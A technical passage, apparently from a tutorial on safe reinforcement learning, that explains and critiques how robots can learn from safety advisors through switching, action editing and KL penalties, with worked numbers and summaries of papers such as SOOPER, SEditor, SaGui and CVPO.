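The ranges cover two versions of the advisor, except on the robot arm, where the researchers ran only one. In the maze and the basic block task, the critic gave a warning before most accidents, but the advisor failed to prevent them. The two-step warning in the maze may have left the advisor too little time. On the robot arm, the critic never gave a warning before a violation, so a better advisor would not have helped. The researchers suggest calling a human supervisor when the advisor is the weak part, but this only works if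 the critic warns the human early enough.

### Switching when an expert disagrees

Relabelling discourages overrides only if the advisor earns less reward than the actor could. If the workshop's advisor earned a reward of 8 each time it took over, the actor would do best to keep proposing *fast* and let the advisor override it.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) faced this problem with a simulated car in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. Their advisor is an expert driver, and the switch uses the expert's probabilities instead of a safety critic. If the expert gives the proposed action a probability of at least η, the car executes it. Otherwise the expert drives. With η = 0.05, this is the same as the workshop's switching rule, because the advisor gives *fast* a probability of only 0.02, which is below the threshold.

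Each intervention counts as a cost, with a limit of 20 per episode, to stop the actor from relying on the expert. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit in the usual way, with an added correction that damps the multiplier's swings. The actor also learns from the expert's driving. In states where the expert took over, training raises the estimated value of the expert's actions and lowers that of the actor's.

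They trained on 100 road layouts and tested on 50 new ones, five times per method. During tests, each policy drove without the expert.

| Policy driving alone | Success rate | Mean cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| actor trained with the expert | 85% | 0.56 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 65% | 2.21 |
| imitation of recorded expert driving | 57% | 0.13 |
| actor trained without the limit on interventions | 0% | 1.00 |

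A cost of 1 usually means one collision. The imitator had the fewest collisions, but it averaged 15 km/h, while the actor trained with the expert averaged 27.5 km/h. Without the limit (last row), the actor learned to steer straight for the edge of the road, which brought in the expert during training but ended the drive in the test.

Training with the expert produced almost no collisions. But the expert had needed a long training run, so the method moves much of the trial and error to an earlier stage. In a small trial on one map, a human supervisor replaced the expert. The actor reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, with a total training cost of 6.14. SAC-Lagrangian needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%, with a cost of 452.5.

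### The bound on training failures

Peng and colleagues also bound the expected discounted number of failures during training, V. If the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε in every state, then

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · ( 1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ) ),

where K is the largest amount of action space that the switch accepts in any state. With discrete actions, K is the largest number of acceptable actions. Raising η makes the switch stricter and lowers the bound.

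The 1/η term comes from counting the accepted actions that are unsafe. The expert assigns each accepted action a probability of at least η and all unsafe actions a total probability of at most ε, so at most ε/η accepted actions can be unsafe. The actor chooses each of these with probability at most 1, so its chance of failing on an accepted action is at most ε/η. The expert adds at most ε to the chance of failure when it takes over.

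The chance of failure at any step is therefore at most ε(1 + 1/η), and adding up the discounted steps gives

V ≤ ε(1 + 1/η)/(1 − γ).

This is already a bound, and it doesn't need the K term, which comes from a longer comparison with the expert's future failures in the published proof. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05, two acceptable actions, and an expert that fails at most once in 1,000 steps, the published bound is 21.9 failures, and the shorter argument gives 2.1. If the expert drove all the time, the corresponding bound would be 0.1.

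Both arguments rely on the actor's probability for an action being at most 1. This is true of discrete actions, but the simulated car has continuous steering and acceleration, for which a policy has a probability density that can exceed 1, so the bound as proved doesn't strictly cover the experiment. The assumption about the expert is also demanding, because it has to hold in every state, including awkward positions that only the actor would get into. When Peng and colleagues substituted weaker experts, with success rates of 60% and 30%, training became more dangerous.

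### Handing over before the cost budget runs out

A switch can also depend on how much harm the episode has already caused. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present a method called SOOPER, which starts with a safe but unambitious advisor from a simulator or recorded data. At step t, the robot executes the actor's proposal only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q̄_c(s,a) < d,

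where d is the cost budget for the episode. Q̄_c(s,a) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the advisor for the rest of the episode. It comes from a learned model of the environment, with an extra charge at every step where the model is uncertain.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already used 6. If the actor's proposed action has an estimated future cost of 3, the total is 9 and the actor keeps control. If the estimate is 4.5, the total is 10.5 and the advisor takes over. The estimate assumes that the advisor takes over after the proposed action, so the actor keeps control only if, by this estimate, the advisor could still finish within the budget on average.

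Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof requires an advisor that is already safe, environment dynamics that meet a smoothness condition, and a model whose error estimates are reliable. In the experiments, the error estimates come from disagreement among several neural networks. This is a reasonable practical substitute, but the proof doesn't show that these estimates are reliable.

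The actor practises in the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as a proposal would trigger a hand-over. The actor then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the advisor would have collected from that point on. In the workshop, proposing *fast* would end the episode with about 3.68, and *careful* would earn 6. Relabelling in *Recovery RL* produces the same comparison, but here the actor can make it without triggering a real hand-over. An earlier method, SAILR, also ended episodes at the hand-over but let the designer choose the final reward.

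A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the actor to collect data that improve the model. As the uncertainty shrinks, the penalty it adds to Q̄_c also shrinks, so the actor can keep control in more situations. Under the same assumptions, the total reward lost relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the physics the advisor had trained on. It matched or beat every competing method that also stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER stayed within the limit and ended with about twice the advisor's reward.

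### Editing the proposed action

Switching discards the actor's proposal even if a slight change would make it safe. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, let a second policy, the editor, adjust the proposal instead. Their method, SEditor, deals with continuous actions such as steering or throttle. The editor observes the state and the proposal and outputs a correction, and the robot executes

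proposal + 2 · correction,

cut off at the ends of the permitted range. If throttle runs from −1 to 1, a proposal of 0.9 and a correction of −0.3 give 0.3. The factor of 2 allows the editor to move a proposal from one end of the range to the other, so it can override the actor completely. In most states the proposal is already safe and the right correction is close to zero, which makes the editor's task easier to learn.

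The actor maximises the estimated return Q of the edited action, so its gradient passes through the editor, much as it passes through the product in Plisnier and colleagues' method. The editor minimises

max( 0, Q(s, proposal) − Q(s, edited action) ) + λ · Q_c(s, edited action).

The first term is the reward lost by making the edit, and the second is the expected future cost, weighted by the Lagrange multiplier λ. In the workshop, the editor changes *fast* to *careful* when λ is between 44.4 and 600, as a fixed penalty did.

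Yu and colleagues set a strict target of at most one violation per 2,000 steps and trained each method nine times on 14 simulated navigation and racing tasks. They scored each policy by dividing its task performance by that of SAC without constraints, and reduced the score in proportion if violations exceeded the target. A score of 1 means the policy matched unconstrained SAC while meeting the target.

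SEditor averaged 1.10. The best alternative, a single policy with a double-sized network and a Lagrange multiplier, averaged 0.67, so the extra network capacity alone doesn't explain the gain. SEditor's average exceeds 1 because it outperformed unconstrained SAC on several tasks, especially those that involved pushing a box. On three of the four tasks that only required reaching a goal, SEditor and the alternative scored nearly the same. On the hardest racing task, SEditor scored 0.57 and the alternative 0.08.

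On the navigation tasks, an editor that wrote a whole new action earned less reward than one that corrected the actor's action. On the racing track with obstacles, the actor made almost no progress when the editor limited the size of its changes rather than the reward they lost. The size of a change does not determine how much reward it loses, since a small turn of the wheel can ruin a lap and a large change of action may lose no reward.

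SEditor starts with no information about danger, so it exceeds the limit early in training, and its violation rate sometimes rises above the target later. Yu and colleagues object that *Recovery RL* needs recorded failures and that its critic stays fixed once the actor starts training. *Recovery RL* does need recorded failures, but it continues to update the critic.

Editing can also keep the actor from learning to propose safe actions. If the workshop's editor turns every *fast* into *careful*, both proposals earn 6, so the actor has no reason to prefer *careful*. This does no harm while the two policies run together, as they do in Yu and colleagues' experiments, but if a designer removed the editor after training, the robot might go back to *fast*. Peng and colleagues' limit on interventions gives their actor a reason to learn safe proposals, and they tested that actor without the expert.

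## Penalising the actor for departing from the advisor

A KL penalty changes the actor during training, whereas multiplication, switching and editing intervene when the robot is about to act. The actor loses reward when its probabilities depart from the advisor's, so it learns to behave somewhat like the advisor and can then run without it.

### The best policy for a single choice

With one decision to make, the actor maximises

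Σₐ π(a) · r(a) − β · D(π‖μ).

The best policy is

π*(a) = μ(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_b μ(b) · exp(r(b)/β).

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and rearrange it to get r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/μ(a)) + β ln Z. Putting that expression into the objective in place of r(a) gives

β ln Z − β · D(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy and its score is β ln Z. The appendix to *Safe-Support Q-Learning* reaches the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

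The formula multiplies two policies, like the product rule of Plisnier and colleagues, but the actor's factor now comes from the rewards. In the workshop with β = 2, an actor using that factor alone would choose *fast* 88% of the time, *careful* 12% and *stop* under 1%. Multiplying these by the advisor's probabilities and rescaling gives 20%, 78% and 3%.

| β | fast | careful | stop | D(π‖μ) in nats | Mean reward | Failure risk |
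|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0 | 3.68 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 5.27 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 6.63 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | under 0.01 | 2.09 | 8.61 | 6.9% |
| near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.91 | 10 | 10% |

Each further relaxation of the penalty gains less reward for the risk it adds. Going from the advisor's own behaviour to β = 5 gains about 2.7 units of reward per percentage point of added risk, mostly because the robot stops less and goes *careful* more. The gain falls to 1.0 per point between β = 5 and β = 2, and to 0.5 between β = 2 and β = 1, because by then the extra reward comes from *fast*.

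The ratio of two actions' probabilities shows what β does:

π(fast)/π(careful) = (0.02/0.58) · exp((10 − 6)/β).

The advisor favours *careful* by odds of 29 to 1, but the other action has the higher reward. The actor is equally likely to choose either action at β ≈ 1.19. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

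When the actor's and advisor's policies are multiplied, as in Plisnier and colleagues' method, the actor can cancel the advice without penalty. The KL term lowers the actor's score for doing so. At β = 2, an actor that always goes *fast* scores 10 − 2 · 3.91 = 2.18, while the best policy scores 5.42.

### Actions the advisor never takes

If μ(a) is zero, π*(a) is zero too, whatever the reward and however small β is. If the workshop's advisor never goes *fast*, then as β approaches zero the actor settles on *careful*, with a reward of 6 and a risk of 1%.

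A very small probability gives much weaker protection. If the advisor goes *fast* once in a million crossings, an actor with β = 0.25 goes *fast* about 94% of the time. The penalty depends on the logarithm of the advisor's probability, so cutting that probability from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the penalty for always choosing the action, from 4.6β to 13.8β.

Most policies for continuous actions are Gaussian, and a Gaussian gives every action positive density. With a Gaussian advisor, the actor can still choose any action if the reward is large enough or β is small enough.

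### Decisions over many steps

When actions affect later states, the value Q(s,a) replaces the immediate reward in the formula:

π*(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β).

Q itself satisfies a modified Bellman equation, the recursion that links the value of an action to the value of the next state:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ · β · ln Σ_b μ(b|s′) · exp(Q(s′,b)/β) ].

The logarithm, known as a "log-sum-exp", is a soft maximum that replaces the value of the best next action in ordinary Q-learning. It approaches the average value of the advisor's actions as β grows, and the value of the best action the advisor ever takes as β nears zero. In the workshop it equals 4.53 at β = 5, 5.42 at β = 2 and 6.51 at β = 1.

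*Safe-Support Q-Learning* proves that the equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for Q multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so repeated updates from any starting point lead to the same values. If the advisor chooses uniformly at random, D(π‖μ) equals a constant minus the entropy (randomness) of π. SAC's entropy bonus is therefore equivalent to the KL penalty with a uniform advisor.

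The penalty also affects decisions the actor makes before it disagrees with the advisor. Suppose the robot can either enter the workshop or take a detour that earns 6 with no risk, and the advisor has no preference between them. An actor that maximises reward alone enters the workshop, because it can earn 10 there by going *fast*. With β = 2, the workshop is worth only 5.42 after the penalty for disagreement, so the actor takes the detour 57% of the time.

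With finitely many states and actions, if the actor π uses only actions that the advisor μ also uses in each state, any sequence of events possible under π is also possible under μ. So if the advisor can never reach an unsafe state, neither can the actor, whatever the value of β and however badly the actor has learned Q. But this requires the advisor to have no chance of an unsafe outcome, and the actor to give exactly zero probability to every action the advisor excludes.

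### Training a guide without the task

Yang and colleagues use the penalty in SaGui, short for "safe guide". Their advisor, the guide, trains without a task reward, so it could learn to do nothing. They therefore reward it for the distance it covers at each step and add a bonus for randomness. They use SAC-Lagrangian to keep its cost within a limit.

The guide trains before the task and its goal exist. During the real task, a mapping removes the goal-related sensor readings from the robot's observations before the guide receives them. The guide therefore receives information about the hazards but not about where the robot should go, so the actor, or student, has to be a separate policy.

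Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that meets its limit on expected cost in the training environment also meets the limit in the real task. The proof has three conditions:

- The two environments offer the same actions.
- The limit in the real task is no stricter than the one in training.
- The mapping merges two states only if their expected future costs are equal for every action and every later policy.

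The third condition is the hardest to meet. A guide trained on a dry simulated floor has no such guarantee on a wet real floor. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not provide useful safety information if the cost function or the robot's trajectories change.

### How strongly the student follows the guide

At each step, SaGui adds β · ln(μ(a|s)/π(a|s)) to the student's reward. The average of this term over the student's own actions is −β · D(π‖μ), so SaGui penalises the actor-to-advisor KL. A diagram in an earlier version of the paper, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), gives the opposite direction, D(μ‖π), which would be infinite if the student never took an action that the guide sometimes takes. The reward formula in both versions implies D(π‖μ), and the algorithm uses that formula.

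The added term splits into β · ln μ(a|s), which favours actions that the guide is likely to take, and −β · ln π(a|s), which favours randomness. The algorithm adds only the first part to the reward. SAC handles the randomness with a weight of its own, κ, which it adjusts to keep the policy above a minimum level of randomness. The best policy for one choice then becomes

π(a) ∝ μ(a)^(β/κ) · exp(r(a)/κ),

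which matches the earlier formula only when κ = β. In the workshop with β = 2, the student goes *fast* 20% of the time if κ is also 2, but only 6% if κ is 1. Lowering the weight on randomness makes the student concentrate on *careful*, which has both a good reward and the guide's approval.

SaGui sets β equal to λ, the Lagrange multiplier on the student's cost, so a designer doesn't have to choose it. The pull towards the guide therefore strengthens while the student exceeds its cost limit and weakens once the student is safe. According to the 2022 version, the algorithm treats the β inside the reward as a constant at each update, so that only the student's cost can change λ.

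Yang and colleagues argue that the guide's influence vanishes once the student is safe, leaving the original constrained problem. This is true if the student can earn its best reward without reaching the cost limit. If the limit restricts the reward, the multiplier has to stay above zero to keep the student within it, so the pull towards the guide remains. In the workshop with the owner's 5% limit, the exact KL penalty and β = λ, the multiplier settles at about 1.23. The student then earns 7.76, while the best policy within the limit earns 7.78. This loss is small, but it would be larger with a guide that almost never took the useful action.

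### Who acts during training

The penalty does little to protect the robot at the start, because the student has not yet learned to follow the guide. SaGui therefore also shares control during training, which Yang and colleagues call composite sampling. They tested two rules:

- Under *linear decay*, the guide starts with full control and its share falls steadily to zero. Early in training, the program chooses between guide and student at every step, and later it chooses once per episode.
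- Under *control switch*, the student starts every episode. After the first step with a positive cost, the guide takes over until the end of the episode.

Control switch responds to harm that has already happened, unlike the hand-overs in *Recovery RL* and SOOPER. This makes sense if the limit allows several minor violations per episode, but it wouldn't help a robot that a single failure would destroy. It also relies on the guide to behave safely from whatever state the student was in when the guide takes over.

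Sharing control complicates learning because some of the student's data come from actions it would rarely choose. SaGui weights each recorded action by the student's probability of taking it divided by the probability under the policy that took it, and clips this ratio to between 0.1 and 2. If the guide took an action with probability 0.6 and the student would have taken it with probability 0.3, the weight is 0.5. Under control switch, SaGui also stores the two policies' experience separately and draws 75% of the training data from the student's.

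### Results with SaGui

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without touching hazards or fragile objects. Each unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

| Task | Robot | Obstacles | What changes between episodes | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| static | point robot | 1 hazard | neither goal nor obstacles | 5 |
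| semi-dynamic | car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | goal position | 8 |
| dynamic | point robot | 8 hazards, 1 vase | positions of goal and obstacles | 25 |

They ran every method ten times and reported learning curves. They changed one part of SaGui at a time on the static task to find out which parts mattered.

| Change | Cost during training | Student's final policy |
|---|---|---|
| no distance reward for the guide | within the limit | good, but slower to learn |
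| fixed KL coefficient | no effect on safety | slower to learn |
| KL coefficient reduced on a schedule | no effect on safety | slower to learn |
| guide collects all the data | within the limit | not a safe optimal policy |
| student collects all the data | over the limit at first | about as good as with full SaGui |

On this task, shared control made training safe, and changing how the KL coefficient was set affected only the speed of learning. The student that collected its own data still had the KL penalty but broke the limit early in training, so the penalty was not enough to make early training safe. None of these changes removes the KL term, so the experiment doesn't show how well shared control would work without it.

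When the guide collected all the data, training stayed safe but the student did not learn a good policy. The guide has no information about the goal, so much of its experience is of little use for reaching the goal. The student also gets no data on what its own actions would lead to.

In the wider comparison, SaGui with control switch stayed within the limit throughout training on all three tasks. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, another constrained method, started without a guide and exceeded the limit early in training. They eventually found safe policies on the two easier tasks but not on the dynamic one. Pre-training these methods on the guide's distance reward didn't make them safer and sometimes made them worse, which suggests that a safe starting policy can become unsafe when trained on a new reward. Linear decay was unsafe on the two harder tasks, and Yang and colleagues attribute its weaker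 performance to a shortage of early data from the student.

The expert-guided driving method of Peng and colleagues was the only other method that stayed safe throughout, and its expert had already been trained on the real task. SaGui's guide had never encountered the goal, yet its student still reached similar reward quickly. When the two actors ran alone, only SaGui's was safe. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the KL penalty.

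That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Yang and colleagues adapted the expert-guided method to their setting by replacing its limit on interventions with the limit on cost. Peng and colleagues' own actor also failed without the expert when it was trained without the limit on interventions, so the adapted method may have failed because its training no longer discouraged the actor from relying on the expert.

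The comparison also leaves out the resources and time needed to train the guide. Yang and colleagues justify this by arguing that one guide can be reused for many tasks, which spreads the training effort across them. Yang's (2023) dissertation, *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, pairs SaGui with a more ambitious guide that learns to visit as wide a range of states as it safely can.

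### Learning only from safe experience

SaGui lets the student act and allows some cost. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* is stricter and requires that the robot never enter an unsafe state during training. The advisor, which the paper calls the behaviour policy, collects all the experience and never changes. The actor learns from that experience without controlling the robot.

The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task, but it needs enough randomness to try different actions within the safe region. The researchers build it either by adding randomness to hand-written rules or a conventional controller, or by fitting a policy to a recorded dataset that contains only safe transitions. A fitted policy can still choose actions that lead outside the recorded states, so during training the learner uses only the recorded data and the fitted policy never controls the robot.

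If the training data are safe because the robot has never gone *fast*, they contain no evidence that *fast* is dangerous. A neural network may assign *fast* a high value by extrapolating from other actions, and ordinary Q-learning then uses that value in its target. The log-sum-exp target reduces this error because it gives little weight to actions that the advisor rarely takes.

The algorithm first learns Q with the modified Bellman equation, then holds Q fixed while deriving the actor. For discrete actions, the closed-form formula gives the actor directly. For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral that usually can't be calculated exactly, so the algorithm averages exp(Q/β) over a sample of the advisor's actions. A small sample can miss rare actions. If the advisor goes *fast* 2% of the time, a sample of ten actions contains no *fast* action in 82% of cases, and the target is then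 too low.

The continuous actor is a Gaussian policy that the algorithm fits to the formula. When the advisor is a controller with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the fit minimises the average of

(actor's action − controller's action)² / (2σ²) − Q(s, actor's action)/β.

The KL penalty has become a squared distance from the controller. For the same β, it penalises departures from a controller with little noise more heavily than departures from a noisy one.

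### What counts as never

The method's safety depends on the assumption that the advisor's trajectories stay within the safe set. The paper calls this assumption mainly conceptual and accepts a small probability of unsafe states in practice. A designer can check the rules in every state of a simple grid, but showing that the assumption holds for a robot with a neural-network advisor may be as hard as the original safety problem.

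The algorithm also smooths the advisor, as mentioned earlier. With n actions, the smoothed probability is

(1 − η) · μ(a|s) + η/n.

The original advisor still collects the data, so smoothing does not make training more dangerous. But the final actor uses the smoothed advisor, so it loses the exact zero probabilities that would rule actions out.

Suppose the workshop's advisor chooses *careful* 60% of the time, *stop* 40% and *fast* never. With η = 0.01, its smoothed probability for *fast* is 0.0033. If the estimated value of *fast* is still zero because the robot never tried it, an actor with β = 1 almost never goes *fast*. If the network wrongly estimates the value at 10, the actor goes *fast* 23% of the time. So after smoothing, the actor's safety also depends on the network's value estimates for untried actions. A designer could avoid this by reapplying the advisor's original zeros before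 using the actor.

### Results on two small tasks

The researchers tested the method five times on each of two standard problems. In FrozenLake, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid to a goal while avoiding holes. In CartPole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. An episode ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, and the researchers count anything beyond 9 degrees as unsafe.

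On FrozenLake, the new method and ordinary Q-learning learned from the same safe advisor, and both ended up succeeding more often than the advisor. The new method learned faster and varied less between runs. Ordinary Q-learning also overestimated the value of states near the holes, whereas the new method's values increased smoothly along the safe path.

The researchers compared the new method on CartPole with ordinary deep Q-learning and five methods designed for learning from fixed data. With discrete actions, the new method reached the best possible return, while most of the other methods failed or were unstable. It also learned stably with continuous actions when the advisor imitated a conventional controller. When the advisor came from a dataset instead, it became too cautious and performed poorly, which the researchers attribute to an inaccurate fit of the advisor.

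To compare safety fairly, the researchers grouped policies with similar returns. At most levels of return, the pole tilted less under the new method and exceeded 9 degrees in fewer episodes. It still exceeded that angle in some episodes, so the trained actor did not fully meet the strict requirement placed on the training data.

Both tasks are easy cases for this approach because the safe behaviour is also the rewarding one. Keeping the pole near upright earns more reward, and an agent that falls into a hole never reaches the goal. The workshop is harder because the most rewarding action is the most dangerous. None of the competing methods was designed for safety. The experiments therefore show that the KL penalty helps a program learn from limited safe data, but not how the method compares with a constrained one when reward and safety conflict.

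The choice of advisor may also explain why learning from the advisor's data alone worked here but failed in SaGui's ablation. The hand-written advisor in FrozenLake already favours the path to the goal, and the controller in CartPole already balances the pole. SaGui's guide can only move around safely, so its student has to collect its own experience of the task.

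## What changes when the divergence is reversed

If the penalty changes from D(π‖μ) to the advisor-to-actor KL, D(μ‖π), the actor loses reward for neglecting actions that the advisor uses. For a single choice, it now maximises

Σₐ π(a) · r(a) − β · D(μ‖π).

The only part of D(μ‖π) that depends on the actor is −Σₐ μ(a) · ln π(a). A small increase in π(a) therefore changes the objective at the rate r(a) + β · μ(a)/π(a). At the best policy, this rate is the same for every action the actor uses, since otherwise the actor could gain by moving probability from one action to another. If we call the common rate λ and solve for the probability, we get

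π(a) = β · μ(a) / (λ − r(a)),

where λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. (It has nothing to do with the price of a cost constraint, which usually has the same symbol.) In the workshop with β = 5, λ is about 10.57. The table compares the two penalties.

| β | Penalty | fast | careful | stop | Mean reward | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | D(π‖μ) | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 5.27 | 1.4% |
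| 5 | D(μ‖π) | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 5.57 | 2.4% |
| 2 | D(π‖μ) | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 6.63 | 2.8% |
| 2 | D(μ‖π) | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 8.06 | 6.6% |
| 1 | D(π‖μ) | 0.65 | 0.35 | under 0.01 | 8.61 | 6.9% |
| 1 | D(μ‖π) | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 9.02 | 8.3% |

The same β isn't equally strict in both directions, so comparing the penalties at equal risk is fairer. With D(π‖μ), the actor reaches a risk of 2.4% at β ≈ 2.28 and earns 6.40. With D(μ‖π), it earns only 5.57 at that risk, mainly because it stops in 19% of crossings instead of 4%.

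The formula also ensures that every action the advisor might take keeps a nonzero probability. Since λ is never more than β above the highest reward, each action keeps at least a fraction β/(β + gap) of the advisor's probability, where the gap is the difference between its reward and the highest one. At β = 1, *stop* keeps at least one eleventh of its original 40%, or 3.6%. Under D(π‖μ), its probability falls to 0.06% because it declines exponentially with the gap.

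### A finite price for a forbidden action

Each term of D(μ‖π) contains the factor μ(a), so an action that the advisor never takes adds nothing to the sum. The formula then gives that action zero probability, unless λ equals that action's reward. In that case the formula becomes 0/0, and the action gets the probability left over from the other actions.

Suppose the workshop's advisor has probabilities of 0, 0.58 and 0.42 for *fast*, *careful* and *stop*, and β is 5. Solving for *careful* and *stop* alone gives λ = 9.70, which is below the reward of 10 for *fast*, so the actor can gain by going *fast* occasionally. We set λ to 10, which gives *careful* a probability of 5 · 0.58/4 = 0.725 and *stop* a probability of 5 · 0.42/10 = 0.21. The remaining 6.5% goes to *fast*, although the advisor never chooses it. The divergence D(μ‖π) is only about 0.16 nats, while D(π‖μ) is infinite.

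In this example, the actor avoids *fast* completely only if β is above about 5.35. At β = 1, it chooses *fast* 81% of the time.

If an actor copies the advisor with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes a forbidden action, the advisor-to-actor KL is −ln(1 − ε). This is 0.01 nats when the actor takes the forbidden action 1% of the time, 0.11 at 10% and 0.69 at 50%. The divergence is the same whether the action scratches the robot or destroys it. Because this KL preserves the advisor's options without forbidding new ones, a designer who uses it for safety has to exclude dangerous actions in some other way.

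### Copying an advisor from recordings

The reversed divergence, D(μ‖π), is useful when the designer has recordings of an advisor but not the advisor itself. A program can reduce it by raising the average of ln π(a|s) over the recorded actions, because the rest of the divergence doesn't depend on the actor. This method is called behaviour cloning, and it is the simplest form of imitation learning. Estimating D(π‖μ) would require the advisor's probability for every action the actor tries, which recordings don't provide.

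A cloned actor copies the harm in the recordings too. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, study recordings that achieve high reward at varying cost, with no labels for either. They first prove that the actor's return is at least

J(μ) − (2A/(1 − γ)) · √D,

where μ is the policy behind the recordings, D is the largest value of D(μ‖π) in any state, and A is the largest difference between the value of an action and the average value of the actor's actions in that state. Cloning therefore protects reward if the recordings are good. In practice they minimise the average divergence instead of the largest, which is a reasonable substitute only if the recordings cover enough states.

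For safety they add a cost critic. It learns from a second, smaller set of recordings that someone has marked as undesirable, such as drives through red lights. A network learns to assign a higher total cost to these recordings than to ordinary ones, and the actor's loss becomes

−(average of ln π(a|s) on recorded actions) + α · (estimated future cost of the actor's actions).

The weight α increases when the actor's choices look more costly than the recorded ones.

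On six simulated tasks with speed limits or hazards, with five training runs each, plain cloning reproduced both the high reward and the high cost. Adding the cost critic made the policy safer, bringing its cost close to that of a constrained method trained with the true reward and cost labels, while the KL term kept the reward high. On one task, this version's performance declined as Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of marked recordings from 50 to 5.

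### When the actor cannot match the advisor

If the actor can represent any distribution and the objective doesn't include reward, minimising either divergence makes the actor match the advisor exactly. The direction matters when the actor is more limited, as a Gaussian policy usually is.

Suppose a robot can steer around an obstacle on either side. The advisor chooses a steering value near −1 half the time and near +1 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The Gaussian actor with the lowest D(μ‖π) matches the advisor's overall mean and variance, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. It steers between −0.5 and 0.5, towards the obstacle, 38% of the time, although the advisor almost never does. Its D(μ‖π) is 1.6 nats, while its D(π‖μ) is about 18. An actor that instead minimises D(π‖μ) settles on one side, with a divergence of 0.69 nats, and never learns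 the other route.

Spreading out can help when the actor might otherwise miss a better option. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) illustrates this with a one-dimensional problem that has two good regions, near −1 and +1, with the right one slightly better. The Gaussian actor starts at −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The paper computes a target distribution from the action values and the current policy, then fits the actor to it using each direction of the divergence. The first update moves the actor left if it minimises D(actor‖target) and right, towards the better region, if it minimises D(target‖actor).

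That result uses exact averages. When the program estimated the target from 1,024 actions sampled from the current policy, only 26.4% of batches gave the rightward direction, because the samples rarely reached the better region. Sampling from a distribution three times as wide raised this to 99.9%. The robot doesn't have to execute the sampled actions, because the critic evaluates them, but the critic's estimates have to be accurate far from the current policy.

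### A safe target for each update

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of fit to meet a cost limit. At each update, its method, CVPO, computes a target policy q that meets the limit according to the critics, then trains the actor to imitate q. The target acts as the advisor for that one update, and CVPO doesn't train a separate advisor.

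In the first step, the program finds the q with the highest estimated return, subject to two limits: q's expected future cost must be at most d, and the average D(q‖π_old) over states must be at most ε₂, where π_old is the current actor. The solution is

q(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp( (Q(s,a) − λ_c · Q_c(s,a)) / η ).

Here λ_c sets how heavily cost is penalised, and η sets how far q may move from the current actor. CVPO finds both by solving a small convex optimisation problem at every update, instead of adjusting λ_c gradually as ordinary Lagrangian training does. When actions are continuous, it samples several in each state and represents q as weights on those samples.

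In the second step, the program maximises the average of ln π(a|s) under q, which minimises D(q‖π). This is behaviour cloning with weighted actions, so it needs the critics' values but not their derivatives with respect to the action. A constraint keeps D(π_old‖π) below ε so one batch of data can't change the actor too much.

Suppose that, before an update in the workshop, the actor's probabilities for *fast*, *careful* and *stop* are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which gives a risk of 8.15%. With the owner's limit of 5% and ε₂ = 0.343 nats, the target policy's probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, which gives a risk of exactly 5% and earns 7.5. If ε₂ were below about 0.28, no policy within the KL bound would meet the limit, so the first step would have no solution.

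If ε is about 0.08, the second step moves the actor only halfway to the target, to probabilities of 0.625, 0.325 and 0.05. Its risk is then 6.6%, so a safe target doesn't guarantee a safe actor after one update.

Liu and colleagues prove that an actor that already meets the limit can recover from a bad update if ε is smaller than ε₂. The second step keeps D(π_old‖π) below ε, and the first step of the next update allows any target whose divergence from the new actor is at most ε₂. The old actor, which met the limit, is therefore an allowed target. The paper also bounds the cost after a single update. Both results depend on accurate critics, and Liu and colleagues name better estimates of future cost as an open problem.

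They tested CVPO with simulated robots on five tasks, and averaged ten training runs in the main comparison:

- A car had to circle quickly without leaving a safe zone.
- A point robot and a car each had to reach a series of goals among fixed obstacles.
- The same two robots had to do so among moving obstacles as well.

The baselines included three off-policy Lagrangian methods, which reuse old data as CVPO does, and three on-policy constrained methods, which learn only from fresh data.

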